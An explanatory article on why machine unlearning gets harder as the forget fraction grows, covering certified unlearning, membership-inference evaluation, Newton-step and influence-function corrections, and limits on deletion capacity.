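# Why machine unlearning gets harder as the share of training data to be forgotten grows

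## What does it mean to unlearn a share of the training data, and what counts as harder?

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if its training data had never included certain examples. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most of the early research responded to privacy law, especially the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A person may invoke that right after a company has trained a model on their data. Erasing the record from the company's database does not change the model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still reflect it.

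The company could train a new model without the record. This may take minutes for a small model, but it is impractical to retrain a large one after every request. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Researchers have developed shortcuts that adjust the existing model at a fraction of the cost, but these tend to work less well when a request covers a larger share of the training data. How much worse they work, and in what respect, depends on a few definitions.

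### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Suppose a company has trained a model on 100,000 customer records and is then asked to remove 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them. The records to be removed are the forget set, and the remaining 99,900, 99,000 or 90,000 are the retain set. If the forget set has m records and the full training set has n, the forget fraction is m/n, which here is 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

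The standard for judging any unlearning method is the retrained model, which the company would get by running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. A shortcut usually produces a slightly different model. The part of that difference due to the forget set is the residual influence.

A model with no residual influence from the deleted records may still answer questions about them correctly. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They illustrate this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives an example its training-set label, minus the probability that a model trained on everything except that example does so. A photograph of a cat mislabelled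 "chair" scores high, because no model would call it a chair without having trained on that photograph. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero, because the other cats in the training set are enough for a model to label it correctly.

The target therefore depends on which records are deleted. If the company removes 100 ordinary cat photographs out of many thousands, the retrained model still recognises cats, and so should the unlearned one. If the 10,000 deleted records include nearly all the cats, the retrained model will probably fail to recognise cats, and the unlearned model should then fail too.

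Language model researchers often use "unlearning" more loosely, to mean training a model to refuse certain questions or suppressing a dangerous topic. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should apply only where there is a precisely specified forget set and a retrained model to compare with. A blanket refusal does not qualify under their definition, because a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer to the same question. The narrower sense is the one that matters for deletion requests, and the only one in which a forget fraction has a clear meaning.

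### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

The starting parameters and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, so two models trained on identical data will differ. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model is therefore weak evidence of whether unlearning worked. The formal definitions instead compare the probability distributions over models that unlearning and retraining produce.

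Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as the retrained model. Retraining does this by definition. Other exact methods split the training data into parts, train a separate sub-model on each, and retrain only the sub-models whose parts contain data to be forgotten. If the forget set is spread over all the parts, these methods take as much computation as full retraining. Approximate unlearning takes less computation, but its output is only meant to be close to the retrained model. Some approximate methods continue training on the retain set for a while; others use gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the model's error on the forget set.

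Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved bound on the remaining difference. The usual bound has two parameters, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged. In words: whatever feature of a model one chooses to look for, unlearning may produce it more often than retraining does, or less often, by at most a factor of e^ε and a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and with ε = 1 it is about 2.72. When both parameters are zero the distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

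The condition comes from differential privacy, which limits what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that unlearning treats the forget set as private and the retain set as public, whereas differential privacy protects every record from the start.

A model can have parameters very close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. In its linear model, each training record has a feature that no other record shares, and the model puts a non-zero weight on that feature only if the record was in the training data. A shortcut might shrink the weight almost to zero, but anyone who inspected it would still know that the record had been there. Certified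 methods add enough random noise to mask what the shortcut leaves behind. The more it leaves, the more noise they need, and noise makes a model less accurate.

Proofs of this kind are easiest for convex models, whose training loss has no separate local minima where training could settle. Deep neural networks are not convex. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), therefore sorts approximate methods into those with no guarantee, those with a guarantee for convex models, and those whose guarantee extends to non-convex models, typically through further training on the retain set with added noise.

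### Testing by membership inference

When there is no proof of unlearning, researchers test for it, usually with a membership inference attack, which tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues describe the unlearning version as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the forget set or one that the model never trained on. The attacker, who knows the training and unlearning procedures and can use them to train practice models, must then decide which kind of example it is. If the unlearning was perfect, the attacker can do no better than chance.

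The (ε, δ) condition limits how reliably any attacker, with any amount of computing power, can tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. Let a and b be the rates of the attacker's two possible mistakes. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, adapt a theorem from differential privacy by which a + e^ε·b and b + e^ε·a must both be at least 1 − δ. If the two error rates are equal and δ is negligible, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 47.5% for ε = 0.1, close to the 50% of random guessing, but it falls to 27% for ε = 1 and about 5% for ε = 3, so a certificate with a large ε guarantees little. One can also use the theorem to estimate, from the error rates of an actual attack, how large ε must be.

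Such an estimate depends on how strong the attack is. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks that apply one decision rule to all examples, as is usual in unlearning research, substantially overstate the privacy that unlearning provides, compared with attacks that fit a separate rule to each example. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) targeted the most vulnerable examples. Against a method that uses gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% of the forgotten images in two standard image collections while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones, and up to 54% of targeted short word sequences in a collection of Wikipedia text. Random guessing would have identified 1%. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of attack can change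 which of two unlearning methods ranks higher. Some language-model studies use other measures, such as the TOFU benchmark's forget quality score, a p-value from a comparison of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Retraining without the deleted records removes all their influence, whatever the forget fraction. If a company deletes 10,000 of its 100,000 records and retrains, it removes them as completely as if it had deleted only 100. Retraining also takes slightly less compute, because each pass over the data covers 90,000 records instead of 99,900. Unlearning therefore gets harder as the forget fraction grows only for shortcuts that avoid full retraining, where "harder" can mean three things.

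"Harder" can mean that the same method, applied with the same effort, leaves more of the data's influence in the model. If the company applies one fixed correction, or trains the model for another hour, the model ends up further from the retrained one after the larger request than after the smaller one.

"Harder" can mean that reaching the same closeness takes more computation. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the number of steps its own certified method needs, assuming the loss is smooth and has a single minimum. The bound grows with the square of r/(1 − r), where r is the forget fraction. With a training set of 100,000 records, going from 100 deleted records to 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 102, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by a further 121. These are worst-case figures,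 and the bound is very low when r is small, so a steep rise need not mean a lot of computation.

Finally, "harder" can mean that the model loses more utility at the same closeness, where utility is how well it still performs on everything it was not asked to forget. One cause is the noise that certified methods add. In the method of Van Waerebeke and colleagues, the noise is proportional to r/(1 − r) for a given level of protection and number of steps. In their test on a simple classifier, this method had the lowest error of those compared at forget fractions of 0.3% and 2%. At 10%, its error was higher than that of the uncertified methods, which add no noise.

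The three trade off against one another, so a claim about any of them means little unless the other two are held fixed. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two extreme cases. A company with unlimited computation can preserve accuracy by retraining, while one that doesn't need accuracy can satisfy any request immediately by releasing a model that never depended on the data.

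Some published scores combine different meanings of "harder". In a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described by Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, the organisers asked nearly 1,200 teams to remove some users' photographs from a model that estimates age from faces. They capped running time at roughly a fifth of the time needed for retraining, then multiplied a score for forgetting by the model's accuracy relative to the retrained model. A method that struggled could leave some of the photographs' influence in the model or reduce its accuracy, and the combined score alone would not show which.

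Sources also disagree somewhat about the baseline for utility. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual aim as performance similar to that of the original model, while the competition used the retrained model as its reference. The choice hardly matters at a forget fraction of 0.1%, but at 10% the retrained model may itself be less accurate because it learned from less data. The retrained model is the better reference for large requests because measuring against the original would wrongly attribute that loss to the unlearning method. Each of the following sections specifies which meaning of "harder" it addresses.

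### Number of examples or fraction of the data

Ten thousand records are 10% of a training set of 100,000 but 0.01% of one of 100 million. Some unlearning results depend on the number of records forgotten and others on the fraction, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one to the other.

At least for models with a single minimum, the limit on how far the best-fitting parameters can move when data are removed depends on the fraction removed, r. Van Waerebeke and colleagues derive this limit in two steps. At the original optimum, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set, each weighted by its share of the data, cancel exactly. Removing the forget set leaves the retain set's gradient unbalanced, with a size of at most L·r/(1 − r), where L is the largest gradient any single example can have. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the new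 optimum is at most (L/μ)·r/(1 − r) from the old one. For 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records out of 100,000, r/(1 − r) is about 0.001, 0.010 and 0.111. A training set a thousand times as large would give the same values for the same fractions.

With differential privacy, the strength of the guarantee depends on the number of records deleted, not their share of the training set. A company can train with enough noise that no single record has much effect, and then leave the model unchanged when it receives deletion requests, but the protection weakens as more records are deleted. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) uses a version of the definition in its proofs under which a guarantee with parameter ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for k records. By this measure, the guarantee for a request to delete 10,000 records is 10,000 times weaker than for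 a request to delete 100.

The size of the training set, n, matters again when accuracy has to stay fixed, because more noise can be added without losing too much accuracy when the dataset is larger. Huang and Canonne calculate the deletion capacity, which is the largest number of examples a method can unlearn while its expected error stays below a set level. If everything else is equal, this capacity is proportional to n, so the limit on the number of examples becomes a limit on the fraction. The bound that Guo and colleagues prove for removing a batch in a single correction also depends on both how many records are removed and how many remain.

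Experiments seldom separate the effect of the number of examples removed from the effect of the fraction removed. They usually take one dataset and remove more and more of it, as Van Waerebeke and colleagues did with a set of handwritten digits, at fractions from 0.1% to 10%. The number and the fraction then rise together, so either could explain a decline in performance. To tell their effects apart, an experimenter would also have to vary the size of the training set.

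## Why does a single correction leave more behind when more data is removed?

The simplest way to avoid retraining is to correct the trained model once. A company estimates how far the parameters would shift if it retrained without the forget set, then moves them by that amount. The estimate can be very accurate for a small request, but its error usually grows faster than the request does. "Harder" means that the same method, with the same effort, leaves more influence from the forget set in the model. For linear models, we can work out exactly why this happens.

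### How far the best weights move

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The output might be the probability that a customer will cancel a subscription. Training finds the weights w that minimise the total loss

L(w) = ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + ... + ℓₙ(w) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

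where ℓᵢ(w) is the model's error on record i and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. The last term is a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call regularisation, and λ is its strength. Because of the penalty, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λn in every direction and has a single lowest point, w*.

At w*, the gradients of the records and the penalty sum to zero. Deleting m records removes their gradients and their share of the penalty's gradient, which total Δ, so the gradient on the retain set is −Δ.

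As in the limit that Van Waerebeke and colleagues derive, dividing this gradient by the minimum curvature, here λ(n − m), shows how far the lowest point can move. Guo and colleagues assume that no record's gradient is larger than some value C. The size of Δ is then at most 2mC, with at most mC from the records and mC from the penalty, so the lowest point moves by at most

2mC / (λ(n − m)).

Like the earlier limit, this one is roughly proportional to the forget fraction when requests are small. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) proves a similar limit, proportional to m/n, for a wider class of convex models.

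Some movement is necessary, since the weights of a retrained model would move too. What matters is how closely one correction can reproduce it.

### The Newton step

The correction that Guo and colleagues use is a Newton step. The company first computes Δ. It then computes the curvature of the retain set's loss at w*, in the form of a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H. Finally it divides one by the other and adds the result to the weights:

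new weights = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

A single correction would land exactly on the new lowest point of the loss if the curvature were the same everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the correction usually ends slightly off that point.

The effect is easy to calculate for a model with a single weight and no penalty. Suppose that 20,000 of a company's 100,000 customers cancelled their subscriptions, and the model gives every customer the same probability of cancelling, 20%. If 1,000 of those who cancelled ask for their data to be deleted, a retrained model would give 19,000/99,000, or 19.19%, and one Newton step gives 19.20%. If 10,000 of them ask, a retrained model would give 10,000/90,000, or 11.11%, but one Newton step gives 12.54%. Making the request ten times as large makes the error about 117 times as large. The step leaves 1.5% of the necessary change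 undone for the smaller request and 16% for the larger one.

In this model, each record contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability. This contribution is 0.16 when p is 20%. As the weights move to the new optimum, it falls to 0.155 for the smaller request and 0.099 for the larger one, but the Newton step uses 0.16 in both cases. Dividing by a curvature that is too high makes the step too short, and the shortfall grows with the distance to the new optimum.

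### The bound for a batch

Guo and colleagues measure what is left by the gradient of the retain set's loss at the new weights. This gradient residual is zero only if the weights are those of the retrained model. It equals the change in curvature along the step multiplied by the step itself. Since the change in curvature is at most proportional to the length of the step, the residual is at most proportional to the length squared. Substituting the limit on the step's length gives their bound for a batch of m records:

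gradient residual ≤ 4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)).

Here n is the number of training records, C is the largest gradient any one record can have, λ is the strength of the penalty, and γ is the fastest rate at which the second derivative of one record's loss can change. For logistic regression, with each record's features scaled to a length of at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4.

When only the size of the request changes, the bound depends on m²/(n − m). With n = 100,000 records, this is about 10.1 for a request of m = 1,000 and about 1,111 for m = 10,000. Removing 10% of the data instead of 1% therefore raises the bound about 110-fold.

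The gradient residual is a sum over all the remaining records. Dividing its bound by the minimum curvature, λ(n − m), gives a bound on the distance from the retrained weights. This bound is proportional to (m/(n − m))², so it depends only on the forget fraction, and it rises 121-fold between 1% and 10%. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a closely related correction. Removing a forget set changes the model by order m/n, while the error of the correction is of order (m/n)². The error is therefore a tiny part of the change at small forget fractions, but a larger part as the fraction grows.

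The bound is a weak guarantee. Leaving the model unchanged would produce a gradient residual of at most 2mC, and for logistic regression the Newton step's bound is lower than this only when m/(n − m) is less than 2λ². That limits the forget fraction to about 2% with a strong penalty of λ = 0.1, and to 0.02% with λ = 0.01. Above those levels the step may still work well, but the worst-case bound does not guarantee it.

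Quadratic growth is also the worst case, and the error grows more slowly for a typical forget set. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression on records with normally distributed features. With d features, the Newton step's error grows in proportion to md/n² for a random forget set and (m² + md)/n² for the worst one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, so the growth is not an artefact of a loose proof.

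The gradients of randomly chosen records partly offset each other, so removing m of them moves the optimum in proportion to √m. The error left after the correction grows with the square of that movement, so a random request ten times as large leaves about ten times the error, not a hundred times. The 10,000 customers in the example above had all cancelled, so their gradients pointed the same way. If the company had deleted 10,000 customers at random, the cancellation rate would have stayed close to 20% and there would have been little to correct.

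Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof requires m and d to be much smaller than √n, which is about 316 for 100,000 records. They expect random forget sets to follow a similar pattern beyond that range, but have not proved it. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) gives a sharper analysis of a noisy version of the step, which is relevant to how much a company can delete before accuracy suffers.

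### Measuring the curvature again

The bound grows much more slowly if the company deletes records one at a time and measures the curvature again at the new weights after each deletion. Guo and colleagues prove that the total residual after m deletions is then at most m times the bound for a single removal. Going from 1,000 deletions to 10,000 therefore raises the bound about tenfold instead of 110-fold. They attribute the faster growth for batches to measuring the curvature only once.

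In the subscription example, the company could delete the 10,000 customers in ten groups of 1,000 and recompute the curvature each time. The final probability would be 11.33%, compared with 12.54% after a single step and 11.11% after retraining, so the ten smaller steps remove about 85% of the single step's error.

Suriyakumar and Wilson's method shows that the improvement comes from recomputing the Hessian, not from keeping each request small. Their algorithm also handles deletions one at a time, but it uses the original Hessian throughout to save computation, and its error bound still grows with m²/n². The saving is considerable for models with many weights, because each deletion takes a number of operations proportional to d², while inverting a new Hessian takes a number proportional to d³.

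A company can also delete the whole batch in one Newton step and then take a second step from where the first ended. In the subscription example this gives 11.18%, which is closer to the retrained model than the result of the ten smaller steps. This is because the second step corrects the error of the first, while none of the smaller steps corrects the errors of those before it.

Some models need more than one step even for small requests. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models with roughly as many parameters as training examples. For these models, one Newton step is unreliable, but two are enough if the number of deletions stays fixed as the dataset grows. The paper also calculates how many steps are necessary when the number of deletions grows with the dataset, but more slowly than the cube root of the dataset's size (the cube root of one million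 is 100). These results do not extend to requests to delete a fixed percentage of the data, because the number of deletions would then grow in proportion to the dataset.

### The exception: least squares

Least-squares regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared differences between its predictions and the true values. The curvature of this squared error is the same at all weights, so the Hessian that the company measures at the old optimum is also correct at the new one, and the Newton step gives exactly the retrained model. Guo and colleagues point out that the gradient residual is zero and the method needs no noise.

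The simplest case is a model that predicts the same spending for every customer. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average. To delete 10,000 of 100,000 customers, the company subtracts their spending from the total and divides by the 90,000 who remain. The Newton step does the same calculation, and it is exact whether the company deletes 1% of its customers or 90%.

The error in a single correction comes from curvature that changes between the old optimum and the new one. Removing more data can increase this error by moving the optimum further, but a large request isn't enough by itself to make the correction inaccurate. A stronger penalty helps because it keeps the weights from moving as far.

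### Hiding the residual with noise

Outside least squares, the Newton step leaves a residual that might reveal something about the deleted records. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding noise to the training loss. Before training, the company draws a random vector b and adds the term b·w to the loss, which shifts the optimum by a random amount. A model retrained without the forget set would also have a random shift. If the residual is small compared with the noise, an observer cannot reliably tell an imperfect deletion from an unusual draw of b.

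The amount of noise sets the removal budget, the largest total residual that the noise can hide. If each component of b has standard deviation σ, the budget is

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

and ε and δ are the parameters of the certified guarantee. With δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so for ε = 1 the budget is about 0.23σ. A stricter guarantee, with a smaller ε, leaves a smaller budget for the same noise.

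For each new request, the company calculates the Newton step and a bound on the residual that step would leave. It adds this bound to the total of the bounds from earlier requests. If the new total is within the budget, the company applies the step; otherwise, it retrains from scratch on the remaining data with fresh noise.

Under the worst-case bounds, a batch of 20 removals may leave up to 20², or 400, times the residual of a single removal, so a budget that covers 400 removals one at a time covers a batch of only about 20. The company could enlarge the budget by adding more noise. But to be sure of covering a request for 10% of the data instead of 1%, it would need about 110 times as much noise, which would make the model less accurate.

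In practice, Guo and colleagues use a less pessimistic bound on the residual, calculated from the actual data and Newton step instead of the worst possible values for both. To test it, they trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and deleted digits one at a time or in batches of ten. The data-dependent bounds were several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case ones, so they allow several orders of magnitude more removals before retraining. The true residual was much lower still.

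The running total of the data-dependent bounds grew roughly linearly, both for single deletions and for batches of ten. This does not contradict the quadratic bound, because the number of batches increased while their size stayed the same. The experiment shows that residuals from similar requests add up steadily, but it did not test what happens when a single request grows from ten records to a thousand.

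Guo and colleagues ran a larger test on one million photographs from LSUN, a collection of scene images. A network trained on public images converted each photograph into a list of features, and they applied their method only to the linear classifiers that used those features. Accuracy was 88.6% for an ordinary version of the model and 83.3% for a version with enough noise and regularisation to support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1. Each removal took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for retraining.

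These 10,000 removals are only 1% of the training set. The company also loses the 5.3 percentage points of accuracy even if nobody ever asks for deletion, because it has to choose the noise and the penalty before training.

### Influence functions and large groups

An influence function correction takes less computation than a Newton step. It uses the curvature of the full training set, including the forget set, so a company can compute the Hessian once and reuse it for any request. That curvature can be wrong both because it still includes the deleted records and because curvature changes as the weights move. The second error also affects the Newton step.

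The second error appears even in least squares. In the spending example, an influence function divides the correction by all 100,000 customers instead of the 90,000 who remain, so it makes 90% of the necessary change. If the request covers 1,000 customers instead of 10,000, it makes 99% of the necessary change.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions, and made 1,700 groups from each dataset. Most groups contained similar examples, such as points with nearly the same value of a feature, because removing these should change a model more than removing random ones. The researchers then retrained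 the models without each group and compared the actual effects with the predictions.

The predictions ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the predicted effects were often far too small, and the absolute errors could be large. A company could use such estimates to find out which of its data sources matters most. Unlearning also requires an accurate estimate of the size of the change, because a correction that is too small leaves some of the forget set's influence in the model.

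Koh and colleagues also derive a formula for how much influence functions underestimate the effect of deleting identical copies of one example. If the copies supply a share s of the curvature in the direction of that example, the Newton step predicts a change in the model's output 1/(1 − s) times as large as the influence function predicts. The factor is 1.1 if the copies supply a tenth of the curvature, 2 if half, and 10 if nine-tenths. A forget set that is a small fraction of all the data can therefore cause a large error if few similar examples remain.

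On most of the datasets, the Newton step was much closer to the actual effect than the influence functions were, so most of the influence functions' error came from keeping the deleted records in the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins later proved that the Newton step is more accurate when the number of features is much larger than the number of deletions. They also propose an improvement to the influence function that takes little computation. It adjusts the Hessian separately for each deleted example, then multiplies the summed correction by n/(n − m). In their tests on artificial data and film reviews, this was about as accurate as the Newton step for random forget sets, and its advantage over the ordinary influence function was greatest when those sets were large.

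The strong rank correlation holds for these datasets but not in general. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial examples in which the influence function and the Newton step predicted changes in opposite directions.

### Deep networks

The bounds above do not cover deep networks. A deep network's loss is not convex, training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the curvature may change sharply over a short distance. The Hessian is also too large to compute exactly for most networks, so researchers have to approximate it.

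Influence functions can fail in deep networks even for single examples. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimated effect of removing each example with the result of further training without it. On MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. In an experiment small enough to compute the exact Hessian, deeper networks had more strongly curved losses and larger errors. These results mean that a large request starts from a poor approximation, but they do not show what happens as the forget set grows.

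Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the forget fraction from 1% to 30% of MNIST in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*. With logistic regression and a strong penalty, the Newton step and the influence function both produced models close to the retrained one. With a small convolutional network of about 22,000 parameters, both gave estimates far from the actual change in the model's loss on the forgotten data.

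They also deleted 20% of the data one example at a time and added noise. The Newton step was less accurate than retraining, by 1.5 percentage points for logistic regression and 10.25 points for the network. Some of this loss comes from the noise, so the figures do not isolate the error of the correction. The network's guarantee also had ε = 100, which offers no meaningful protection.

Qiao and colleagues' method does better because it follows each example's effect through every update of the original training run, instead of relying on the curvature at a single point. It stores each effect as a vector, which the company can later add to the model to delete that example. Under the convexity assumptions of the earlier methods, its error bound grows in proportion to m instead of m². In the test with 20% deletion, the network's accuracy was 2.25 points below that of a retrained network. The method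 has to store one vector, as long as the model's list of parameters, for every training example.

A poor result for a deep network may come from a bad approximation of the influence function or from the size of the forget set. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed the first cause by differentiating through the whole training run to calculate the influence function exactly. They fixed all the randomness in training, deleted random subsets of the data, and compared the predicted losses on test examples with the losses after retraining.

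With 1% of the data deleted, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. An existing approximate method reached 0.25 on the image network. At this fraction, then, earlier estimates were inaccurate mainly because of the approximation, not because a group was deleted. The accuracy at 1% may not hold for larger requests, because even the exact influence function is a first-order estimate. It measures the effect of giving each example slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates linearly to full deletion. If deep networks behave like the linear models above, the estimate will become less accurate as larger deletions change the model more.

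More recent work on language models suggests another difficulty with groups. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether three approximate influence methods could identify the sentences responsible for what the full model had learned. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

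Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence functions estimate the effect of deleting one example at a time and can miss the combined effect of deleting a group. If a hundred sentences state the same fact, deleting any one may barely change the model, but deleting all of them may remove the fact. Adding up the hundred near-zero estimates would not predict that change.

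## How much can be deleted before accuracy must suffer?

A large deletion request can reduce accuracy both because the model has less data to learn from and because certified methods add noise. For convex models, researchers have calculated how many records a method can delete before the model's error on new data must exceed a set limit. "Harder" here means losing more accuracy at the same level of protection.

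### Deletion capacity

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, call this number the deletion capacity. They measure utility by the excess risk, F(w) − F*, where F(w) is the expected loss on new data of a model with weights w, and F* is the lowest expected loss that any weights could give. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which

E[max F(unlearned model) − F*] ≤ 0.01.

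The maximum is taken over every forget set of up to m records, and E averages over random training sets and the randomness in the algorithms. The limit of 0.01 is arbitrary, and later papers replace it with a general value α.

The maximum makes this a strict test because the deleted records are the most damaging ones that someone who has seen the training data could pick. The test also compares the unlearned model with the best possible model instead of the retrained one, so it counts any accuracy that retraining itself would lose.

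Sekhari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from a million flips, with squared error as its loss. If a request removes 100,000 flips that all came up heads, about 400,000 heads remain among 900,000 flips, and the estimate falls from 50% to 44.4%. The company can make this update exactly, as in the average-spending example, so the deleted flips have no residual influence and no noise is needed. But the estimate is now off by 0.056, and squaring that error gives an excess risk of 0.003. The excess risk reaches 0.01 after about 167,000 such deletions, so the deletion capacity of exact unlearning is about a sixth of the data. If the company cared only about fitting the remaining flips, it could delete all but one of the million.

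Sekhari and colleagues prove that every method faces a limit of this kind. For at least one convex problem, the deletion capacity at ε = 1 is at most cn, where c is a constant below 1, even if the method can use the whole retain set. Their proof takes two slightly different sources of data and deletes the records that distinguish them. The remaining data look the same in both cases, so any method that unlearns properly must give nearly the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

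### Differential privacy as unlearning in advance

The simplest certified method is to train with differential privacy and leave the model unchanged when requests arrive.

The cost of this approach depends on how many people the noise must hide at once. With parameter ε, removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of e^ε, and removing a second by e^ε again, so for m records the factor may reach e^(mε). This rule is known as group privacy. To keep the factor for the whole group at e^ε, the company has to train with ε/m for each record. The necessary noise is inversely proportional to this parameter, so hiding 1,000 people takes about 1,000 times as much noise as hiding one. (The parameter ρ that Huang and Canonne use behaves like the square of ε, which is why it grows with the square of the group's size.)

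The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation proportional to m/(nε). In a model with d weights, the combined noise moves the model about √d times as far. Keeping that distance below a fixed limit gives a deletion capacity of roughly nε/√d. Sekhari and colleagues show that when n is below about √d/ε, a method that ignores which records are in the request may be unable to delete even one.

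Huang and Canonne found the exact form of this limit. For convex losses, the capacity at excess risk α is proportional to

nεα / √(d log(1/δ)).

For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, √α replaces α. With α = 0.01, this makes the capacity ten times as large, ignoring constant factors.

Among methods that protect everyone in advance and store nothing about the training data beyond the model, some method achieves these capacities, and for some losses none can do better. The second part was harder to prove, because group privacy only guarantees that protecting m people is at most m times as hard as protecting one. In general, a better design might make it easier, but Huang and Canonne rule this out for a particular linear loss.

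They argue that a company that already trains with differential privacy for other reasons has accepted the loss of accuracy from the noise, so it can honour this many deletions without losing any more. They do not recommend differential privacy as a way to unlearn.

### How knowing the forget set helps

A method that waits for the request needs to hide less, because it knows which records to remove. The Newton step removes most of their influence and leaves an error of at most order (m/n)². Sekhari and colleagues therefore need noise proportional to (m/n)²/ε in each weight, compared with (m/n)/ε for differential privacy. When they keep the total below a fixed limit, the deletion capacity becomes proportional to

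n√ε / (d log(1/δ))^(1/4).

The fourth root matters for models with many weights. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, deletion capacity falls tenfold under differential privacy but only by a factor of about 3.2 with the Newton step.

Unlike the Newton step of Guo and colleagues, theirs adds noise when the company deletes data rather than during training, so the original model loses no accuracy. Theirs also works without the retain set. The company stores the Hessian of the full training loss, which takes d² numbers however many records there are, and subtracts the forget set's contribution when a request arrives.

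Sekhari and colleagues left open whether the capacity has to fall as d grows. Allouah and colleagues showed that it does not, at least for strongly convex losses. Their method starts from the old model and continues training on the retain set until the weights are within a chosen distance of the new optimum. It then adds noise whose scale does not depend on the size of the request. A larger request moves the new optimum further from the old model, so the training takes more computation.

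The resulting capacity is of order n√α. Ignoring constants, α = 0.01 gives a tenth of the training set, regardless of how many weights the model has. Allouah and colleagues also cite results from robust statistics on how well one can estimate an average from partly corrupted data. These results imply that no method can improve how this capacity depends on n and α.

### The lowest possible error

Deletion capacity fixes the error and counts the deletions. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy fix the number of deletions and find the lowest excess risk that any (ε, δ)-unlearning method can guarantee. Ignoring constants, it is

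1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the sampling error. Even without deletions, a model trained on n random records differs slightly from the best possible model, and this error shrinks as n grows. The second term is the penalty for unlearning. It grows with the square of the forget fraction, and its exponential factor is close to 1 unless ε is large compared with the number of weights.

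For a training set of 1,000,000 records with a sampling error of 0.000001, deleting 1,000 records (0.1%) gives a penalty of (0.001)², which equals the sampling error. Deleting 10,000 records makes the penalty 100 times as large as the sampling error, and deleting 100,000 makes it 10,000 times as large.

The two terms are equal when m = √n. If the company deletes fewer records than this, the penalty is smaller than the sampling error it has already accepted, but above this point the penalty soon becomes the main source of error. As the training set grows, this crossover falls as a fraction of the data, because adding data reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the penalty for a fixed forget fraction. The crossover is 1% for 10,000 records, 0.1% for a million and 0.01% for 100 million.

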